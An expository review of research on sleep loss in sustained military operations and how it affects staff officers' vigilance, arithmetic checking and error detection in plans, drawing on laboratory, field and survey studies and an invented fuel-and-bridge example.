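# Sleep Loss in Sustained Military Operations and Staff Officers' Ability to Detect Errors

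## What staff officers check, and how little they sleep

Sleep loss in sustained military operations builds up when the same people fight, command and plan around the clock. Military laboratories in the United States, Britain and Canada have studied it for decades, mostly by keeping soldiers awake for two or three days and measuring how well they shoot, drive, calculate and keep watch. Some of this research applies to staff officers, who prepare estimates, plans, orders and reports for a commander. Staff officers also check each other's work before it goes out, because units will act on whatever headquarters sends. An error they miss can strand a convoy or put artillery fire in the wrong place.

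AI agents, systems built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, can also draft such documents, and a tired officer may then be the only person who checks them. Few studies have tested this situation directly, and most conclusions about it are inferences from experiments on other tasks.

### Staffs and operations centres

A battalion has several hundred soldiers and a brigade several thousand, too many for one commander to move and supply from memory, so a staff works out the details. Each staff section covers one area, such as tracking the enemy, planning operations, or managing fuel, ammunition and transport. A staff product is any document the staff produces for decision or action. It usually starts as one officer's draft. Other sections add their parts, and a senior officer, often the executive officer or chief of staff, reads the whole document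 before the commander approves it.

The operations centre is the room, or in the field the cluster of tents and vehicles, where the staff follows events as they happen. People there answer radios, log reports, update the map and pass on orders. In *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*, Belenky, Penetar and colleagues at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, a US Army laboratory, describe the tactical operations centre as busy and noisy 24 hours a day, with people moving about and bursts of static from the radios. Much of the information an officer needs to check a plan comes in through this room, mixed with a great deal that is unrelated to the plan.

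### Four acts of checking

In an invented example, a battalion is about to send out a resupply plan for the next three days. The fuel paragraph says that 60 vehicles, each using 120 litres a day, need 12,600 litres in total. The correct figure is 21,600 litres (60 × 120 = 7,200 a day, times three), so the drafter has swapped the first two digits. The drafter has also routed the convoy over a bridge that a patrol reported destroyed the night before.

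To catch errors like these, an officer has to notice that something needs checking, recompute the figure, run a plausibility check, and act on any doubt. A plausibility check means judging whether a claim can be true given what is already known.

| Act | The fuel figure | The bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The officer stops at 12,600 instead of reading on | The officer stops at the name of the bridge |
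| Recomputing | 60 × 120 × 3 = 21,600 | There is no sum to redo |
| Judging against what is known | The battalion burns 7,200 litres a day, so 12,600 cannot last even two days | The patrol's report is in the log and, if someone has plotted it, on the map |
| Acting on the doubt | Correct the total, tell the supply section, find more fuel trucks | Hold the order, confirm the report, choose another route |

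Finding the two errors takes different kinds of checking. An officer who redoes every sum in the plan will find the missing 9,000 litres but still send the convoy to a river it cannot cross. One who knows the situation on the ground but trusts the arithmetic will keep the convoy away from the river, but the vehicles will run dry before the end of the second day. Both officers have a detection rate, the share of the errors present that a checker finds, of one in two. The rate doesn't show which error was missed or how much harm it could do.

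Staff can sometimes find an error without first noticing that something is wrong. If a unit's routine requires someone to recompute every total, that check will reveal the fuel error even when nobody finds 12,600 odd. Facts about the world get no such routine check unless someone compares the route with the latest reports line by line. The last act can fail even when the other three succeed. With the supply officer asleep at 0400 and the convoy leaving at 0500, the person with the doubt may persuade himself that somebody else has checked the route.

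### Kinds of sleep loss

Continuous operations run day and night, but people could in principle work them in shifts. In sustained operations, the same people keep working with little or no chance to sleep. The US Army once distinguished the two more sharply. *Effects of Continuous Operations (CONOPS) on Soldier and Unit Performance* (Belenky, Krueger and colleagues, 1987) quotes a field manual that defined continuous operations as land combat with some opportunity for sleep, possibly brief or broken, and sustained operations as land combat with none.

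The same review, which the army's leadership had asked for, described a Soviet doctrine in which units fought without rest for two to three days before fresh units replaced them. The US Army had too few troops to do this and too few spare crews to rotate people efficiently. The reviewers concluded that continuous operations would in practice mean short, broken sleep for American soldiers, with stretches of no sleep in between.

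Total sleep deprivation means going without any sleep, usually for 24 hours or more. It is the easiest condition to produce in a laboratory, and most of the older military experiments used it. Sleep restriction means sleeping less than one needs night after night, which builds up a sleep debt. Fragmented sleep is sleep interrupted by noise, calls or alarms, and it is less restorative than the same amount of unbroken sleep. Staff officers can experience all three in one week, for example by sleeping four hours a night beside the radios and then staying up all night before an attack.

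Two processes govern how sleepy a person is. One is a pressure to sleep that builds with each hour awake and falls during sleep. The other is the body clock, a rhythm of about 24 hours that supports wakefulness through the day and evening and favours sleep at night. Performance is worst in the circadian low, from roughly 0200 to 0600. The two processes can offset each other or add up. An officer who rose at 0600 has been awake for 15 hours at 2100, but the body clock still offsets much of the sleepiness. At 0400 the same officer has been awake for 22 hours, and the body clock adds to the sleepiness. A colleague who slept through the afternoon and came on duty at midnight is affected only by the body clock at that hour.

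The 1987 review describes an experiment at Walter Reed in which volunteers stayed awake for 72 hours. They spent at least half of every hour on tests such as letter search, addition, logical reasoning, memory and vigilance, which is the ability to sustain attention and notice rare signals. The researchers multiplied speed by accuracy to calculate throughput, the amount of correct work done per unit of time. Throughput fell by about 25 percent for every 24 hours awake, and it also rose and fell daily with body temperature around this steady decline. Because slow but correct answers also lower throughput, a 25 percent loss does not mean 25 percent more errors.

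The other experiment comes closer to staff work. At Canada's Defence and Civil Institute of Environmental Medicine, subjects worked without a break for 54 hours on tasks that imitated the message traffic of a brigade headquarters. Their performance stayed near its starting level for the first 18 hours, dropped to 70 percent over the next six, held there for 18 hours, dropped to 40 percent over another six, and then levelled off. The drops came with the circadian low, between 0300 and 0600, so a staff that feels it is coping in the evening has little reason to assume it will still cope before dawn. Performance also fell further and sooner than in studies that tested people only intermittently. Belenky and colleagues link this to the continuous workload, and an operations centre during a battle is closer to the Canadian experiment than to intermittent testing.

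The reviewers traced the damage to three mechanisms. Tired people have microsleeps of one to ten seconds, during which performance stops. Between microsleeps they are less aroused than usual and have trouble keeping their attention on selected material. Their mood and motivation also decline, along with their initiative. Each mechanism might affect a different act of checking, though no experiment in the review tested this. An officer could miss the name of the bridge during a microsleep, get the sum wrong through poor attention, or leave a doubt unspoken for lack of initiative.

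The review also lists the features that make a task vulnerable to sleep loss, drawing on earlier work by the sleep researcher Johnson. Performance suffers more on tasks that are long, are done against the clock, involve several mental steps or load short-term memory. Practice, interest and immediate feedback give some protection. Checking a long plan has several of the features that increase vulnerability and provides almost no feedback, since nobody tells the officer that night that he has missed the bridge error. But an officer can often set his own pace, and a supply officer has done fuel sums hundreds of times. By these criteria, a tired officer should miss the fuel error less often than the bridge error, though this is an inference from the list and not a result.

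### How much staffs sleep

At the National Training Center, the US Army's exercise area in the California desert, battalion-sized forces fight a simulated war for 14 days. Belenky and colleagues report in their Walter Reed chapter that members of squads and vehicle crews there averaged between 7 and 8 hours of sleep a night, while personnel at battalion and brigade level averaged little more than 4. The junior soldiers got better at their work over the exercise, but towards the end the senior people were "droning", a Ranger School term for a state in which a person can walk and answer a challenge but hardly grasps the situation or acts on his own initiative.

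These numbers matter because they compare headquarters staff with fighting troops, and the headquarters staff fared worse. However, the chapter omits the number of people and how their sleep was recorded, and the exercises took place decades ago. The contrast in performance is observational and doesn't control for the different jobs that junior and senior people do. Still, an average of a little over 4 hours is worrying. According to the 1987 review, when most people sleep less than 4 to 4.5 hours a night, their mood, motivation and performance deteriorate rapidly, even on the simplest tasks.

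The chapter reports lower figures for Ranger School itself, a 58-day course of simulated light infantry operations. Candidates in one class averaged 3.2 hours of sleep a night. A study of two further classes found an average of 3.6 hours, taken in several naps over each 24 hours. Ranger candidates are students deliberately put under hardship, so their sleep is an extreme case and cannot be used to estimate how much a working staff sleeps.

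Headquarters staff sleep less partly because the extra working hours seem worthwhile for the first few days. Using the 72-hour laboratory data, analysts modelled an artillery unit whose members slept 4, 5, 6 or 7 hours a night. With 4 hours of sleep, the unit had three more working hours a day than with 7, and at first it put more rounds on target. By the third day, its daily output had fallen below that of the 7-hour unit, and it kept falling. This was a computer model of gunnery, not a study of staff work, but it shows how a staff facing a 48-hour crisis could see cutting sleep as a gain and then carry the habit into the second week.

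Rules on rest do little to stop this. *Military Readiness* (2024), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists examples of limits for particular jobs. Army and Marine Corps drivers must have 8 consecutive hours of rest in any 24 and may not drive for more than 10 hours in a duty period. Army air traffic controllers normally work 8-hour shifts. The list has no comparable limit for officers who write or check plans; the nearest entry requires assault helicopter battalions to start a sleep plan within four hours of occupying a main command post. The driver in the invented convoy therefore has a right to rest that the officer who checked his route may not have. A Marine fighter pilot told GAO that crew rest rules cover the night before a flight, but that on other days he planned to go short of sleep to catch up on desk work.

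Soldiers take turns at "staff duty", the round-the-clock watch at a unit's headquarters, and have long missed nights of sleep for it. A shift often means 24 hours awake, and closer to 30 with the briefings before and after, according to the U.S. Army's *Sleep issues bedeviling Soldiers' health*. WFAE (2024), a public radio station in North Carolina, reported that the 18th Airborne Corps had begun to mandate sleep time for soldiers on these shifts. Staff duty is mostly watch-keeping, not the planning work of a staff, but the soldier at the desk may have to judge an incoming report during the circadian low, after a full day awake.

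The best-documented source on officers in real deployments is a survey by Miller, Shattuck and Matsangas (2011), *Sleep and Fatigue Issues in Continuous Operations*. They recruited 49 male officers at the army's advanced course for infantry officers, most of them back from Iraq or Afghanistan. They dropped two who had never deployed to combat and one who reported an implausible ten deployments in six years. Of the remaining 46, 38 were captains, and the average age was 29. The survey's 13 questions covered whether anyone had briefed the officer on a sleep plan; whether the unit worked in shifts, encouraged naps, set aside dark and quiet places and enforced sleep schedules; and how much the officer slept when the pace of operations was low, moderate or high.

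The officers recalled sleeping 7.8 hours a day at a low pace, 6.0 at a moderate pace, and 3.9 at a high pace. They estimated that they spent nearly half of their time at a high pace. The average over a whole deployment, weighted by the time spent at each pace, is about 5.3 hours a day. At a high pace, nearly 60 percent never or rarely napped, and 82.6 percent felt sleep-deprived at least occasionally.

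Few of their units had tried to manage sleep. Thirty-seven of the 46 officers had received no briefing on a sleep plan, although army policy required units to have one. About three quarters said their unit never or rarely encouraged or monitored naps, and two thirds said it never or rarely set aside dark or quiet areas for sleep. A quarter had served in units that never worked in shifts. Two thirds of the officers who had received a briefing thought their unit managed sleep well, compared with a quarter of those who had not. However, only nine had received one, and better-run units may be more likely to give briefings.

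All the data in this survey were self-reported from memory by a convenience sample of volunteers on one infantry course. The high-pace figure of 3.9 hours is close to the National Training Center's figure for battalion and brigade personnel. This agreement gives the survey's figure some support, since the two come from different places and decades, but the support would be stronger if all the respondents had served on staffs.

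In *Characterization of Sleep During Military Operations and the Impact of Deployment-Related Factors*, Harrison, Glickman and colleagues analysed a much larger survey, which included staff work as a category. The 6,118 respondents were US Navy personnel who served in Afghanistan between 2008 and 2012. On average they reported sleeping 5.9 hours a night and needing 6.8 to feel rested. Guards and others in detainee operations averaged 5.4 hours, significantly less than every other group, including command and staff. Navy staff personnel were therefore short of sleep, but their average was well above the 4 hours of the desert exercise. The most likely explanation is that a 14-day mock battle is more intense than a deployment lasting months, and an average over months hides the worst nights.

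The 1987 review held that people who slept more than 4.5 hours a night, which would include those getting nearly six, could continue for long periods without rapid decline, although their sleep debt kept growing. But Harrison and colleagues cite later laboratory work in which sleeping six hours a night over time impaired attention and working memory as much as 24 hours without sleep.

Most American service members also report short nights when they are not deployed. In Defense Department surveys from 2005 to 2018, summarised by GAO, about a third of service members reported 7 or 8 hours of sleep and the majority reported 6 or fewer. GAO also surveyed service members in jobs prone to fatigue, such as flying, aircraft maintenance and missile duty. Of the 190 officers who answered, 127 reported 6 to 7 hours a night, 50 reported less than 6, and half rated their sleep as moderately or extremely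 poor. Only 14 percent of the officers and enlisted members in the sample replied, and GAO warns that the results do not generalise. According to research reported in *At Sleep and Fatigue Management Summit, Military Experts Call Healthy Sleep* (Benedek, 2026), nearly 85 percent of deployed service members get less than seven hours.

Wrist-worn sensors give firmer numbers, though mostly for people outside military staffs. *Ad libitum caffeine consumption, cognitive performance, and sleep in special forces soldiers* describes a 96-hour exercise in which the soldiers slept 12.7 hours in all, about 3.2 hours a day. They got 7.5 of those hours in scattered periods during the first 50 hours and the rest in a single block. Even an ordinary training schedule, with no enemy and no night shift, kept British recruits short of sleep. They averaged between 5 hours 11 minutes and 6 hours 7 minutes a night,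 depending on the week of basic training, in *Reducing scheduled evening training does not improve recruits' sleep duration or quality*.

Headquarters have begun to use the same devices. *Operationalizing Sleep Science* (Fyle and Nixon), an undated poster from the 18th Field Artillery Brigade, reports on 40 soldiers in a rocket artillery battalion during a ten-day training evaluation. Sleep debt averaged 5.73 hours per soldier and ranged from zero to almost 17. Night-shift soldiers had built up a substantial debt, which led the unit to change its planning. The brigade presented the data at the commander's regular update, alongside other measures of readiness. The poster does not give hours slept or separate the staff from the gun crews. In October 2025, Baker reported in *SETAF-AF integrates human performance science to advance mission readiness* that the US Army's task force for southern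 Europe and Africa had become the first headquarters-level command to pilot the army's wearable sensor programme, for a year.

Some surveys also asked about mistakes. In the Navy survey, 1,157 people answered a question on whether sleepiness had led them to have an accident or make a mistake that affected the mission. More than 13 percent of those who slept 3 hours or less said yes, compared with 4 percent of those who slept 4 to 6 hours and 1 percent of those who slept 7 or more. Lopresti, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of insufficient sleep on combat mission performance*, asked army combat platoons in Afghanistan similar questions in 2013. These soldiers slept between 5 and 6 hours on average, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2016). In all, 14.6 percent reported accidents that affected the mission, and they blamed about half of these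 on sleepiness. That is roughly 7 percent of the soldiers, close to the 6 percent who reported a mistake or accident from sleepiness in the 2012 army survey that GAO cites. Gibbons, McManus and colleagues (2025), in *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage*, describe what appears to be the same 2013 survey and give its size as 679 soldiers.

In the Navy data, mistakes rise steeply as sleep gets shorter, as the laboratory work would predict, but this does not prove that short sleep caused them. A dangerous or badly run mission could both reduce people's sleep and cause accidents, and someone who remembers a bad mistake may also remember the nights around it as shorter than they were. Harrison and colleagues expect that the true number of incidents is higher, because service members under-report health problems and tired people do not always recognise their own impairment.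 Checking errors could be under-reported even more. A soldier knows that he has driven a truck into a ditch, but an officer who approved the 12,600 litres at 0400 and never heard what happened to the convoy would honestly answer no to the survey's question.

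## Vigilance: noticing that something is wrong

An officer has to notice the name of the destroyed bridge before he can doubt it, and noticing it takes vigilance. In vigilance experiments, people watch for a rare signal, usually a light, a tone or a shape on a screen, and researchers count the signals they miss and time their responses to the rest. In a staff product, the signal is a figure or a name that doesn't fit.

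Vigilance is easy to confuse with sleepiness, effort and intelligence. Sleepiness, the pull towards sleep, usually goes with poor vigilance, but a sleepy officer may still catch an error that a colleague who feels fresh has missed. Effort helps for a while, but Belenky and colleagues concluded in a 1987 review that no amount of interest, motivation or effort fully counteracts sleep loss. Intelligence helps only after the officer has noticed the problem. Dorrian, Rogers and Dinges, in *Psychomotor Vigilance Performance*, describe stable attention as necessary but not sufficient for normal thinking.

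### Lapses

The first researchers on sleep loss expected long wakefulness to destroy particular abilities. In 1896 Patrick and Gilbert reported that 90 hours awake had impaired movement and thinking in three adults, but early twentieth-century experimenters failed to replicate this. Nathaniel Kleitman and a few associates stayed awake for 60 to 114 hours and found that people this sleep-deprived could still perform normally for short stretches. Some investigators concluded that sleep loss mainly reduced the motivation to perform and left the ability intact.

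Dorrian and colleagues trace a better explanation to the psychologist Bills, who studied how rested people's mental work changed from minute to minute. He counted "blocks", pauses at least twice as long as the average response, and saw more of them as the work went on. Warren and Clarke applied his method to four people who stayed awake for 48 to 65 hours. They could still work at their normal rate, but they blocked more and more often. Kleitman later described these results as "largely negative". Dorrian and colleagues attribute his reading to the assumption that sleep loss had to destroy an ability to matter.

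Researchers at Walter Reed proposed the lapse hypothesis as a general account of this unevenness. *Impaired performance with acute sleep loss* (Williams, Goodnow and Lubin, 1959) is its classic statement. A lapse is a brief failure to respond, or a very slow response, in a person who is otherwise performing. According to the hypothesis, tired people work more or less normally most of the time, but they lapse more often the longer they stay awake. Performance therefore becomes uneven before it becomes uniformly worse. A sentry is the simplest case. His job takes little thought, so he does it adequately between lapses, and the danger is that he will miss something during one.

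The effect of a lapse depends on who sets the pace of the work. If a machine or another person sets it, the worker misses any signal that comes and goes during the lapse. If he sets it himself, the item is still there when he recovers, and he loses only time. The 1987 review describes one Walter Reed experiment in which subjects had to add at a pace set for them, and their performance fell quickly as they went without sleep. In another, subjects worked at their own pace and kept their accuracy by calculating more slowly.

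British research on marksmanship shows the same contrast more starkly. In their chapter on continuous combat, Belenky and colleagues cite work by Haslam and Abraham (1987) in which a soldier could shoot as tight a group at a fixed target after 90 hours without sleep as when rested. When targets popped up at random times and places, performance fell below 10 percent of its rested level. The soldier could still aim steadily, and with a fixed target he could fire whenever he was ready. With a pop-up target, he had to be watching at the right moment, find it, aim and fire before it dropped. The comparison doesn't separate these steps, so failure to notice the target may account for only part of the decline. The chapter doesn't give the number of soldiers or their hit rates.

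Staff officers do both kinds of work. A radio report comes at the sender's pace, but an officer works through a draft plan at his own, so a lapse during the fuel calculation should only delay him a few seconds. Lapses are riskier in reading than in arithmetic because reading doesn't require a response to each line. An officer whose attention fails mid-paragraph may resume further down the page and have no reason to go back. Ticking off each place name against the log would require a response to every item, so some lapses might delay him instead of making him miss an error. This is an inference from how the tasks work, and it assumes that the deadline allows for the delay.

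### The psychomotor vigilance task

Most modern research on sleep loss measures lapses with the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT). The subject holds a small device and watches a blank display. After a random wait of 2 to 10 seconds, a bright red counter appears and counts up in milliseconds. The subject presses a button as fast as possible, which stops the counter and shows the reaction time. Then the display goes blank and the next wait begins. The standard test lasts ten minutes and yields about 90 responses.

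Researchers usually score the number of lapses, the speed of response and the number of false starts. A lapse is a reaction time longer than 500 milliseconds. Speed is 1,000 divided by the reaction time in milliseconds, so a reaction time of 250 milliseconds gives a speed of 4 and one of 400 gives 2.5. A false start is a press before the counter appears, and a person who tries to make up for tiredness by pressing early will have more of them.

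The PVT is deliberately dull and simple. Dorrian and colleagues explain that people reach their normal level within one to three trials, compared with 30 to 60 for a common test of matching digits to symbols. Practice therefore hides little of the loss when PVT scores worsen over a week, and differences in aptitude matter little. Each person's scores are also stable. When nine people who had eight hours a night for sleep took the test over six days, differences between individuals accounted for about 89 percent of the variance in lapses.

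The PVT is limited as a test for staff work because its signal is bright, always appears in the same place and comes every few seconds, and the subject knows exactly what to look for. An error in a staff plan, such as a wrong bridge in a convoy route, has none of these features. The test can measure how often a tired officer fails to respond at all, but not how often he looks at an error and does not notice it.

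### A week of short nights

Walter Reed used the PVT to test how vigilance changes when people sleep too little night after night. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues, 2003) reports a study of 66 people with commercial drivers' licences, 50 men and 16 women. They lived in a laboratory for two weeks. They spent eight hours a night in bed for three days, then 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours for seven days, depending on their group, and then eight hours again for three days of recovery. Everyone got up at 0700, so the groups differed only in bedtime. They had no caffeine and took the PVT four times a day between 0900 and 2100.

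| Hours in bed | People | Average hours slept | Lapses during the seven days | Three days of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 2.87 | Above baseline from day 3 and still increasing on day 7 | Lapses fell after one night but remained above baseline on day 3 |
| 5 | 16 | 4.66 | Above baseline on days 6 and 7 | Lapses still above baseline on days 2 and 3 |
| 7 | 16 | 6.28 | No increase | Speed below baseline on days 2 and 3 |
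| 9 | 16 | 7.93 | No increase | At baseline |

The researchers lost some of the PVT data to equipment problems, so the analysis covers 56 of the 66 people, with 13 to 16 in each group. The result for three hours in bed is still clear, because by the end of the week that group was lapsing more than each of the others. The evidence that five hours impairs vigilance is weaker, because that group's lapses rose above its own baseline but not significantly above those of the groups that spent seven or nine hours in bed.

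The study's results also don't fully fit the lapse hypothesis. In the three-hour group, even the fastest tenth of responses slowed, so people were not working at full speed between lapses. In the five-hour group, average speed had dropped by the third day, but lapses did not clearly increase until the sixth. On these measures, general slowing can come before frequent lapses, although a count of responses over 500 milliseconds is coarse and may miss early unevenness.

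Battalion and brigade personnel at the National Training Center averaged little more than 4 hours of sleep, which falls between the three-hour and five-hour groups. If staff officers respond as the drivers did, their lapses should rise within the first week. The researchers did not analyse any tests taken after midnight, so the drivers' results exclude the circadian low. An officer checking a plan at 0400 would be more impaired than these daytime scores suggest.

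The evidence on six hours of sleep is mixed. The drivers with seven hours in bed slept a little over six and had no more lapses than before. However, the Sleep Research Society's *Why We Need Sleep How Sleep Loss Affects Alertness and Performance* (2024) reports that five nights of six hours are enough for deficits in vigilant attention to build up steadily. Both findings can be true if moderate restriction mostly slows people down, and the seven-hour group did lose some speed.

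Vigilance recovers more slowly than most people would expect. Belenky and colleagues suggest that the brain adapts to short sleep by performing at a lower level, and that this adaptation lasts for several days after normal sleep resumes. This explanation is a hypothesis, but other researchers have also found incomplete recovery. *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction* reports that PVT performance was still below normal after five nights of four hours, even after people then spent ten hours in bed. A staff officer who gets one good night's sleep after a week of short sleep may still be less vigilant than usual.

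### Fifty-four hours as a duty officer

The drivers' button-pressing task bears little resemblance to headquarters work. The closest laboratory imitation of staff work is the Canadian experiment mentioned earlier. Angus and Heslegrave (1985) designed it as a first step towards a full brigade command-post simulation and reported it in *Effects of sleep loss on sustained cognitive performance*. Their subjects were 12 female University of Toronto students aged 19 to 24. Half were very fit and half were not, because the researchers also wanted to study fitness. The students needed no military experience and spent the first day learning the scenario, the military terms and the tests.

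The women got up at 0700 on Thursday and worked from 0900 that day until 1500 on Saturday. Each sat alone in a small room with a terminal and a wall map, playing an operations duty officer in a war between brigades. The researchers removed all clocks and other time cues. They watched the women on closed-circuit television, followed their work on duplicate screens, and woke anyone who fell asleep.

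The 54 hours consisted of nine identical six-hour blocks, each with four work sessions separated by breaks of 5 to 20 minutes. Half of the sessions were mainly message handling. During a 15-minute spell of this work, a new message arrived about every 95 seconds for the first nine minutes and joined either an urgent or a routine queue. The woman opened each message, read it and answered questions about it. She might have to locate a unit, choose the best one for a task, calculate its equipment or estimate when it would arrive. She also moved pins on the map and filed handwritten summaries. She couldn't reopen old messages, so she needed good notes to answer later questions.

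The researchers gave short tests between the messages and longer ones in the other sessions. In the 30-minute vigilance test, the women heard a tone through headphones every two seconds or so. Most tones lasted 250 milliseconds, and the women had to press a key whenever they heard one that lasted only 200. About 11 percent of the tones, or roughly 60, were short. In the logical reasoning test, the women judged whether sentences such as "A is preceded by B" correctly described a pair of letters. In other tests, they matched brigade names to keys as fast as possible, or converted map references into code and back.

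The table gives performance after one and two nights without sleep, as a percentage of each test's starting level.

| Test | Who set the pace | After one night | After two nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brigade names to keys | The subject | 76 | 43 |
| Coding and decoding map references | The subject | 72 | 41 |
| Logical reasoning | The subject | 57 | 26 |
| Detecting short tones | The computer | 66 | 38 |

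On the self-paced tests, these figures refer to correct answers per minute. The women gave far fewer correct answers but hardly more wrong ones, apart from a rise in errors on the brigade-name test around 0500 on the second night. On the vigilance test, they could not slow down and missed tones instead. The same people showed both effects over the same two nights, as the lapse hypothesis predicts. The vigilance figures come from only nine of the twelve women because equipment failures destroyed part of the data for the other three.

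Message handling slowed similarly. The women got faster until about 2100 on the first day, while they were still learning the job. They then slowed over the first night, held steady until around midnight on the second night, and slowed sharply after that, with some recovery near the end. To check whether harder messages were the cause, Angus and Heslegrave had spread 12 decoding questions of the same type throughout the experiment. Response times on these questions showed the same pattern more clearly.

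Angus and Heslegrave analysed the time spent on messages separately from accuracy. They reported no count of misread messages or misplaced units, the figure a commander would most want, because much of the work was a matter of judgement and a mistake in an early message could cause others later. They also gave the women two subtraction tests, one with a changing number to subtract, but did not report the results in the article. The experiment shows how much a tired duty officer slows down and how many tones she misses, but not how many errors she would let through in a plan.

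### Why occasional tests understate the loss

Most earlier researchers had tested people every hour or two, or even once a day, and left them fairly idle in between. Angus and Heslegrave gave several reasons why this makes sleep loss look milder than it is. A few tests a day give unreliable estimates, which also depend on the hour of testing. People recognise a test and make a special effort for ten minutes, which is easier if they have been resting beforehand. Many of the tests were also undemanding, and sleep loss impairs performance less on simple tasks.

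To support this, they compared their results with earlier ones. In two other studies, people kept about 90 percent of their starting performance on reaction tasks after a night without sleep, compared with 76 percent in Toronto. In one of those studies, performance was still at 79 percent on the second night, compared with 43 percent in Toronto. On logical reasoning, Haslam's British subjects scored 71 percent after 24 hours and 35 percent after 48, compared with 57 and 26 percent in Toronto.

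The vigilance results give the argument less support. In an earlier study by Naitoh, detection of tones fell to 60 and 35 percent, slightly lower than the 66 and 38 percent in Angus and Heslegrave's Canadian study. Angus and Heslegrave pointed out that Naitoh's test lasted 50 minutes and theirs only 30, and that longer tests produce larger losses. This is reasonable, but it means that their vigilance figures alone do not show that continuous work causes an additional loss.

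These comparisons also involve different laboratories, subjects and versions of each test. The brigade-name task, for instance, was harder than the usual reaction test because the women had to translate a name into a key. A firmer test would have given the same tasks to one group working continuously and another mostly idle. The closest comparison within the experiment used self-ratings, and the women reported feeling worse during a work session than just after a break. The argument is plausible and fits a busy operations centre, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

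### Missed signals in the field

Field studies put soldiers under real strain, but they also mix sleep loss with hunger, cold and physical exhaustion. Vrijkotte, Roelands and colleagues (2016), in *Sustained Military Operations and Cognitive Performance*, searched for field studies of operations lasting at least 36 hours with little or no sleep. Only 7 of the 589 records they found met their criteria. Five measured vigilance directly, and a sixth compared performance at the start and end of each test. Vigilance fell in four studies.

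One test in these studies resembles proofreading more than the PVT does. Soldiers scan a screen for a faint shape that appears infrequently, in a random place, for two seconds. After a 53-hour training course, soldiers detected almost 25 percent fewer of these shapes than before and took 20 percent longer to respond. In an 84-hour study, correct detections fell by around 60 percent, while false alarms did not change significantly. If checking documents works the same way, a tired officer may raise few queries even when the plan contains errors.

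Vrijkotte and colleagues found no significant impairment of vigilance after more than 80 hours of operations, which seems to contradict the other findings. But the longest study in their review, a nine-day survival exercise, may have allowed more than three hours of unbroken sleep, and the studies used such different tests and courses that the reviewers found them difficult to compare. The result is therefore not good evidence that a staff regains its vigilance on the fourth day.

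The 1987 review also covers military studies of ordinary duties. Over 48 hours without sleep, tank crews became slightly slower to detect targets and missed more of them, while crews who rested between runs improved slightly. The sleepless crews' gunnery and routine maintenance did not decline. Twelve army helicopter pilots completed five long days of flying or simulator work without incident on about 3.5 to 4 hours of sleep a night. By the fourth day, however, they occasionally forgot safety or communication checks or missed a familiar turn. The artillery teams discussed in the next section also neglected tasks that nobody was demanding at that moment.

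### Rare errors in a mostly correct document

Staff products are mostly correct. In a plan of 200 lines, the fuel total and the bridge might be the only errors, making errors far rarer than the short tones in the Canadian test. A more recent experiment might show whether sleep loss does most harm when errors are rare. Honn, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task*, kept 13 people awake for 62 hours and gave 13 others ten hours in bed every night.

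On each trial, an arrow pointed left or right and the subject had one second to press the matching key. On a third of the trials, a larger arrow pointing the other way appeared after a short delay, and the subject had to follow that one instead. A longer delay made it harder to switch in time. The computer adjusted the delay after each of these "change" trials, using two different rules.

Under the easier rule, a correct response lengthened the delay by 2 milliseconds and an error shortened it by 50. The delay settles when these changes cancel out, which happens when errors make up 2/52 of the trials, or about 4 percent. Under the harder rule, both changes were 50 milliseconds, so the delay settles when people get half of the trials wrong.

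In the group that went without sleep, the error rate under the easier rule rose from about 11 percent at baseline to 20 percent. Under the harder rule it stayed at about 50 percent. Almost all of the added errors were failures to respond within one second, and wrong key presses did not increase significantly. These figures come from daytime sessions only.

The doubling is limited evidence about rare mistakes in a document, because the experiment varied how likely the subjects were to make an error themselves, not how often the material contained one. The harder trials also stayed at 50 percent because the computer kept making them easier. The sleep-deprived subjects needed delays almost 100 milliseconds shorter than before to reach the same score, so their performance had worsened there too. Under the easier rule, the computer could not shorten the delay below 20 milliseconds. More than a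 quarter of the trials reached that limit, where the computer could no longer offset the decline in performance, so errors increased.

The signals were also quite unlike the bridge error. They were large and appeared in a known place on about every third trial, and the subjects had been told to expect them. The way people failed may still carry over to staff work. As in the tone test, they mostly missed the chance to respond instead of responding wrongly, even when a shorter delay gave them longer to act on the second arrow. Honn and colleagues caution that adjusting the pace of a task may not protect tired people's accuracy as it does rested people's. A direct test for staff officers would give rested and tired checkers the same long plans, with one or two errors planted in some and twenty in others, and compare the detection rates.

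## Checking numbers: slower first, then steps left out

An officer who stops at the fuel total still has to recalculate it from 60 vehicles using 120 litres a day each for three days. In most experiments, people short of sleep still get simple calculations right but take longer. The slowness does the most harm when there is a deadline or other work waiting, because people then start to skip steps.

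### Throughput

In the 72-hour Walter Reed experiment mentioned earlier (Thorne et al., 1983), throughput (speed multiplied by accuracy) fell by about 25 percent for every 24 hours awake.

According to Belenky and colleagues, people who lose sleep usually slow down and keep their accuracy. Throughput, the number of correct answers per hour, doesn't show whether they have done so. Suppose a rested officer checks 20 totals an hour and gets every one right. After a day awake, his throughput should drop to about 15. He might check 15 totals and get them all right, or hurry through 20 and give the units five wrong answers.

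Slowing down helps the officer catch errors only if he has time to finish. If a plan has 60 totals and must go out in three hours, he would just finish checking them when rested, but would reach only 45 after a day awake. He would miss any error in the other 15, however carefully he checked the rest.

The 25 percent figure summarises a range of laboratory tests and can be read in two ways. If throughput falls each day by a quarter of its rested level, 25 percent of that level is left after three days. If it falls each day by a quarter of the previous day's level, 42 percent is left. *Sustained and Continuous Operations*, an appendix to a US Army manual for mortar platoons, nevertheless gives 25 percent a day as a rule of thumb for the loss of performance in general.

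Individual tasks can depart widely from this rule, as the Canadian command-post results showed. Manning (1985), in *Human Factors in Sustaining High Rates of Artillery Fire*, describes a five-day Norwegian ranger course whose 44 cadets had at most six hours of scheduled sleep. Their scores for replacing symbols with digits fell as low as 65 percent of their pre-course level, and the decline was significant within 24 hours. Their shooting at 25 metres got only 10 percent worse, and not until the third day.

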